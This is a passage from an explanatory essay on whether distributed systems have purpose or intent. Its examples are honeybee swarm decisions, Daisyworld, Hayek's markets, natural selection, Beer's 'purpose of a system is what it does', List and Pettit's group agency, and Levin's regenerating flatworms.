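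Purpose may require a representation of the goal, but that representation could be spread across many parts. A pattern across a million neurons might represent a warm bath even if no single neuron does. One part may store the goal, as in a room thermostat, or many parts may each hold it, as when every member of a search party carries the same photograph. The goal may also exist only in the arrangement of the whole, as it does for body temperature if Romanovsky is right that no part of the body stores a target for it. The homeostat falls between the last two cases, because each relay has its own limit but stability is a property of the four units together.

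### How a honeybee swarm finds a home

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm, which may contain 10,000 bees, hangs from a branch while several hundred scouts look for a hollow to live in. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described in American Scientist (2006) how the scouts choose one. A scout that has found a hollow returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back and repeats the run. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site and its length gives the distance. For an excellent site, her first dance may contain 100 circuits or more. She performs fewer for a mediocre site, so better sites attract new scouts faster.

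In one swarm that the three researchers filmed in July 1997, this took about 16 hours of dancing over three days. The scouts reported all 11 of their sites in the first half, when no site was clearly ahead. In the last few hours, every dance was for the same site.

Experiments on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, showed that a swarm of bees can take off before its scouts agree on a nest site. The island has almost no trees, so the bees had to use the researchers' nest boxes. Swarms offered two identical boxes regularly took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. They began to prepare for flight once about 15 scouts were at one box together, which meant that about 150 were visiting it in all. To test whether this quorum mattered, the researchers placed five good boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to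 leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box.

Swarms also choose well. When researchers offered four boxes of 15 litres and one of 40, nearly every swarm chose the large one, although no swarm found it first. Yet *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* reports that most bees never visit any site, and most that do visit only one. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* likewise reports that individual bees do not appear to compare sites. The swarm compares them through the competition for scouts.

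Seeley et al. found that scouts also interfere with one another's dances. A scout butts a dancer with her head and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. One of these stop signals usually has no immediate effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop dancing. The researchers gave two swarms a choice of two identical boxes and marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited the same one. Once a swarm had chosen, the scouts butted dancers of both colours, which ended the dancing and helped gather the scouts for the flight.

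A model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* makes it possible to work out why the scouts' aim matters. For two equally good sites, it becomes:

dx₁/dt = γu + ρux₁ − αx₁ − βx₁x₂
dx₂/dt = γu + ρux₂ − αx₂ − βx₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the proportions of bees committed to each site, and u is the proportion committed to neither. The constants are the rates at which bees discover a site (γ), recruit others to it (ρ), lose interest (α) and stop rivals (β). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

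d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (ρu − α)(x₁ − x₂)

One site's lead therefore grows if ρu is greater than α. Suppose the sites are tied and the numbers are steady. Without stop signals, the bees that lose interest must balance both the new recruits and the new discoverers, so α is greater than ρu and any small lead disappears. Stop signals send bees back to the uncommitted group. If the signals are strong enough, u rises until ρu exceeds α, and the slightest lead grows into a majority. This works only because scouts aim at their rivals, which puts each dancer in the smaller group at greater risk. If they butted all dancers alike, every dancer would face the same risk and the tie would last. Seeley et al. also concluded from their own models that this cross-inhibition resolves deadlock between equal sites.

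### What in the swarm corresponds to a goal

Honeybees prefer a cavity of more than 20 litres, several metres above the ground, with a small south-facing entrance. Scouts dance longer for sites with these features, so each scout presumably carries some version of the standard. This part of the goal is spread over many bees, like the photograph carried by the search party. The location of the chosen site is also spread over many bees, and an observer can read it from their dances.

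Choosing the best available site is different, because no scout needs to know how many sites there are, which is best or whether the swarm has found it. If this is a goal, it exists only in how the whole swarm is organized. Someone who thinks purpose needs a representation could say that the swarm has no such goal and that the choice is only a useful result of what the scouts do. But people who accept the model of the brain as competing populations of neurons would have to say the same about a person choosing between two flats, unless they could point to something in the brain that represents "the better flat" and has no counterpart in the swarm. They may be able to, since a person can think about the choice itself and decide to wait a day before making it.

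The case for the swarm having a purpose is stronger if purpose depends on natural selection. Scouts probably dance and head-butt each other as they do because colonies whose scouts behaved that way found better homes and left more descendants. Honeybee colonies also have unusually little internal conflict, partly because workers eat eggs laid by other workers, so nearly all the young are the queen's. If selection is what matters, finding a good home is a purpose of the swarm even though nothing in the swarm is in charge. Intent is harder to attribute to the swarm, because nothing in it seems to represent the outcome before the scouts have chosen.

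### Daisyworld

The organisation of a honeybee swarm may be the result of selection between ancestral swarms, but a planet has no ancestors. In the 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable, an idea he called the Gaia hypothesis. The biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that this would require organisms to have foresight or plan. Watson and Lovelock (1983) answered in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* with Daisyworld, a model of an imaginary planet where nothing could plan.

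Only two kinds of daisy grow there. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground does, so they warm themselves and the planet, and white daisies reflect more and cool both. The two kinds respond to temperature identically. At a local temperature of T°C, a daisy's growth rate is:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

Growth is fastest at 22.5°C and stops at 5°C and 40°C. In the main version of the model, 30 per cent of the daisies die in each unit of time. When the populations are steady, growth must balance these deaths. Black and white daisies compete for the same bare ground and have the same death rate, so they must have the same growth rate. Because their temperatures differ, one kind must be as far above 22.5°C as the other is below it. With Watson and Lovelock's values, black daisies are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones, so the black ones settle at 27.5°C and the white ones at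 17.5°C.

If the sun gets brighter, both the black and the white daisies warm up at first. The black ones, which were already too warm, grow more slowly, and the white ones, which were too cool, grow faster. White daisies spread, the planet reflects more light, and each kind returns to its former temperature. Because there is now more cool white ground, the planet's average temperature ends up slightly lower than before the sun got brighter.

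*Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008) gives the range of sunlight in which both black and white daisies survive as 0.75 to 1.38 times a standard value. By the equations it reviews, the planet's temperature falls from about 26°C to about 20°C over this range, while a bare planet would warm from about 6°C to about 52°C. Black daisies can survive alone in somewhat dimmer light, and white daisies alone in somewhat brighter light. In *Daisyworld revisited* (Lenton and Lovelock, 2001), life lasts from 0.68 to 1.50 as the sun brightens. Daisies the same colour as the ground, which don't affect the temperature, last only from 0.74 to 1.11.

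Watson and Lovelock pointed out that Daisyworld contains no physically real reference temperature. The growth equation does include 22.5°C, so every daisy has an optimum in some sense. But neither kind of daisy settles at that temperature, and the planet only passes through it as the sunlight changes. The daisies' steady temperatures, 27.5°C and 17.5°C, follow from the whole system, including how heat moves between patches of ground. This answers the objection that regulation needs foresight.

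Lenton and Lovelock tested the limits of this regulation by suddenly removing half the daisies. Over most of the range of sunlight levels, the temperature recovered within a few generations, but at a level of about 1.35 the rest of the daisies died out. After that, white daisies could not return until the sunlight had fallen to about 1.16.

Evolutionary biologists' main criticism is that Daisyworld is a special case. A black daisy that warms itself also warms the planet, so what helps the individual also helps regulate the planet's temperature. Wood and colleagues say that this is not particularly common in the real world. Watson and Lovelock had tried breaking this link by adding white clouds that formed above black daisies, so that black daisies warmed themselves but cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature fairly steady, because too much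 cooling slowed their own growth. Other researchers have since built versions in which life disrupts or destroys the regulation. How seeds spread may matter too. Wood and colleagues mention an unpublished grid version that doesn't regulate the temperature at all, in which new daisies appear in proportion to the existing totals for each colour.

Critics also complained that Watson and Lovelock had picked two species with exactly the right properties. Dawkins argued that real daisies would cheat by saving the energy needed to make pigment while still enjoying the climate that others maintained. Lenton and Lovelock added cheats that grew faster but left the temperature alone, and life survived over the same range of sunlight as before. In another version, the daisies' colour mutated at random, and selection produced the regulation without anyone choosing the colours in advance. These results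 are a fairly good defence of the model, but they are not evidence about the Earth, which Watson and Lovelock warned they were not trying to model.

Daisyworld's temperature recovers from many kinds of disturbance, so the system meets the behavioural tests of purpose (plasticity and persistence). But white daisies spread because being white keeps each of them cool. Cooling the planet is a side effect, although all of them come to depend on it. Nothing has selected planets for steady temperatures, and no part of Daisyworld represents a steady temperature. If purpose means more than regulation, Daisyworld is probably the clearest example of regulation without a purpose.

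### Markets and natural selection

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave an example of how prices coordinate people who know little about one another. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Manufacturers all over the world then use less of it, and most never learn why it became scarce. This resembles negative feedback, which might suggest that Hayek got his account of markets from cybernetics.

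Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, compared drafts of Hayek's work and found that Hayek had worked out the main elements of his account of markets independently of cybernetics. However, Hayek used cybernetics in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about the mind. He took the idea that the brain contains a model of its surroundings, in which people can try out an action before taking it, from the British psychologist Kenneth Craik. He also adopted the concept of negative feedback from Wiener and others, which helped him explain how people act for a purpose.

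Hayek later used negative feedback in an argument against the idea of social justice. A thermostat needs an error before it can correct anything, and in a market the errors are people's disappointed expectations. For example, a baker who expected to sell 300 loaves a day but sells 200 loses money, which gives him a reason to bake less or do something else. Hayek argued that such disappointments are unavoidable in markets, and concluded that it makes no sense to call the overall result just or unjust.

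That argument suggests a market has no purpose of its own. Unlike a thermostat, it has no single reference value, because the baker, his customers and the miller each want something different. Scout bees share a standard for a good home, which is partly why they can settle on one, whereas people can trade because they want different things. Hayek held that a market serves many separate purposes without ranking them. A government can give a particular market a purpose, for instance by limiting pollution and letting firms trade permits, but that purpose comes from outside, as a thermostat's does.

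Markets don't always correct errors. Lewis reports that the economist Ulrich Witt criticized Hayek for using negative feedback and ignoring positive feedback, which enlarges a deviation. If people buy houses because prices are rising, their purchases push prices up further.

Okasha holds that Darwin's theory gives us reason to reject the idea that evolution is goal-directed, even though many of the organisms it produces are. Natural selection still looks more like an agent than a market does. It seems to reach the same end from different starting points, as when sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies despite their very different ancestors. Biologists also talk quite naturally of what selection "favours". According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha defends treating organisms as agents, with conditions, but thinks that treating selection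 itself as an agent often leads to confusion.

His main condition is unity of purpose: an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke partly fails this condition. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Because the climbing serves the fluke, while the ant's foraging still serves the ant, a biologist who treated the infected ant as a unified agent would misunderstand it.

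Selection would not meet the same condition, because it does not push consistently towards one result. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm lacking that chromosome. Selection spreads this chromosome even though it greatly reduces the fly's usable sperm, while also favouring other genes that help the fly leave more young. Okasha also argues that there is no general theoretical reason to believe that selection maximises fitness. Sharks and dolphins are both streamlined because each had to move quickly through water, which explains the resemblance without a common target.

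Wilson objects that the unity condition may be too strict even for organisms, since people have conflicting aims and still count as agents. Okasha allows for some conflict, but Wilson replies that if unity comes in degrees, it is less clear when to stop treating something as an agent. This makes borderline cases such as the ant difficult to settle. It gives little support for treating natural selection as an agent, because a person with conflicting aims can notice the conflict and give one up, and nothing in natural selection does anything similar.

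### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician who worked on management, proposed a much simpler test: "the purpose of a system is what it does". The essay *POSIWID*, named after the maxim's initials, quotes a 2001 speech in which Beer defended the maxim as a better starting point than assumptions about people's good intentions. He also said it was pointless to claim that a system's purpose was to do something it constantly failed to do.

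Beer's maxim is useful for organisations. Suppose a company's complaints department, whose official purpose is to help customers, answers hardly any complaints. When a new manager shortens the complaint form, the staff add a second form, and when she removes that one, they stop answering the telephone. Someone who followed Beer would ask what the department achieves, and might find that it reliably keeps the cost of refunds down, whereas someone who took the official purpose for granted would blame incompetence. Nobody needs to have planned this, because the habits that save money will survive if managers praise the staff for low costs and never ask about customers.

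Taken literally, the maxim that a system's purpose is what it does makes every effect of a system one of its purposes. A hospital's purposes would include not only treating patients but also using electricity, filling a car park and giving some patients infections. A heart's would include making a thumping noise, and Daisyworld's would include cooling the planet. The maxim also counts failures as purposes. If a hospital can't cure a disease and its patients keep dying of it, their deaths are not the hospital's purpose.

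One way to improve the maxim is to count only the effects that a system acts to restore when something prevents them, which is the idea behind Powers's test for a controlled variable. Nobody at a hospital tries to bring back the infections that a new disinfectant prevents, but the managers want to know why if ambulances stop bringing patients. In the complaints department, the staff did restore the delays each time the manager removed one. This test excludes most side effects, but it readmits Daisyworld, whose daisies restore their temperatures after a disturbance.

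The *POSIWID* essay appeals to survival instead. It holds that the purpose of wheat is to produce more wheat, and that the grain people eat is a by-product. The example is awkward, because grain is the seed from which more wheat grows, but the distinction between what keeps a system going and what else it happens to do is reasonable. Beer's maxim doesn't allow for it, since wheat both reproduces and feeds people. In effect, the essay has moved from Beer's position toward the view that purpose depends on selection or self-maintenance.

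### When a group can have intent

Some groups of people may have intent even if a swarm of bees does not. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued for this in *Group Agency* (2011), starting from a problem in majority voting.

Suppose three trustees run a village hall. They agree to replace the roof if and only if it is about to leak and they can afford a new one. Each then votes on whether the roof is about to leak, whether they can afford a new one, and whether to replace it.

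| Trustee | Is the roof about to leak? | Can we afford a new one? | Should we replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The trustees all agree that they should replace the roof if it is about to leak and they can afford a new one. Each trustee's opinions are consistent, yet majorities hold that the roof is about to leak, that they can afford to replace it, and that they shouldn't. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give all members equal weight, decide every question in the same way, based only on the votes on it, and still guarantee consistent answers to all the questions.

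A group that has to act on its judgements must therefore give something up. The trustees could vote only on the first two questions and let the answers settle the third. They would then replace the roof, although two of the three think they shouldn't. List and Pettit concluded that a group's judgement on a question may differ from that of most of its members, so counting the members' opinions on that question doesn't always show what the group thinks. They did not believe in a group mind separate from the members. What the group thinks on one question still depends on what its members think and do, but it depends on their views across the whole set of questions and on how the group deals with those questions.

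If the trustees record the decision, sign a contract with a roofer and turn down a request to spend the money on chairs, the group has much of what intent requires. It has a written representation of the outcome, and the decision limits what it does next. Ben may still think the hall can't afford the roof, but he signs the cheque in his role as a trustee.

The group's intent is still needed to explain what happens, even if a critic replies that all the intentions here belong to individuals. Anna, Ben and Chloe do each intend to follow the procedure and expect the others to do so, and this may be enough to show that the group's intent consists of nothing more. But a roofer who asked the three trustees separately whether they should replace the roof would get two noes and one yes, and would wrongly expect to lose the job.

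A crowd can't correct itself in this way. At a football match, the people in the front row stand up to see better, so those behind them have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing and nobody sees better than before. Every spectator may think they would all be better off sitting, but the crowd has no procedure for turning that opinion into a decision. It could acquire one, for example if the spectators agreed to follow a steward's signal. List and Pettit's argument therefore applies to groups that can notice a conflict between their judgements and do something about it. Such groups don't need a central controller, since the three trustees have no chairman.

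By this standard, the honeybee swarm lies somewhere between the trustees and the crowd. Stop signals help it avoid supporting two sites at the same time, which is one kind of inconsistency. But scouts vote on only one kind of question, and the swarm has no rule like the trustees' that connects one judgement to another, so it can't find that its conclusions conflict with its premises.

### Cells that rebuild a body

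Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, argues that groups of cells pursue anatomical goals. If someone cuts a planarian flatworm into pieces, each piece can regrow its missing parts, and the cells stop when the worm is complete. Levin treats the correct anatomy as the set point. He thinks the cells store it partly in a pattern of voltages that spans the tissue, so no single cell contains the whole pattern.

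An experiment his group published in 2017 supports this idea by changing what the cells build without changing their genes. The researchers cut pieces from the middle of flatworms and briefly exposed them to octanol, a chemical that closes the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and most of the others grew into worms that looked normal. When the researchers later cut the normal-looking worms again in water without octanol, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads.

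The most interesting worms looked normal, with one head, but something in them had changed what their cells would build after the next injury. Levin can compare this to the shopper's list that differs from what is in the basket. A missing goal was a problem for purely behavioural accounts of purpose, and here a physical state seems to concern a body that doesn't yet exist. But if the worms had stored a new target of two heads, nearly all the new pieces should have grown two. Only about a quarter did, so the treatment may instead have left the tissue unable to settle reliably on either outcome.

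Critics reply that talk of goals adds nothing to an explanation of the mechanism. Closing the channels changes the voltages, the voltages affect which genes are active at each wound, and those genes determine whether a head or a tail grows. A biologist who knew all these steps could predict the number of heads without mentioning what the cells were trying to build. Okasha, though not writing about Levin, raises a related doubt. Understanding how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its stream, so we may call both processes goal-directed only because they look alike to us.

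Levin answers that talking about goals helps researchers find experiments. A researcher who believes that cells build towards a stored target will look for the target and try to rewrite it, instead of tracing every gene involved in making a head. This is a good reason for a laboratory to talk about goals, and by Dennett's standard it may even be enough to make the goal real. It won't satisfy someone who thinks that a goal has to be represented. For them, the next step would be to change the cells' voltages in a specific way, predict the resulting anatomy, and show that the cells reach it by different routes when something blocks the usual one.
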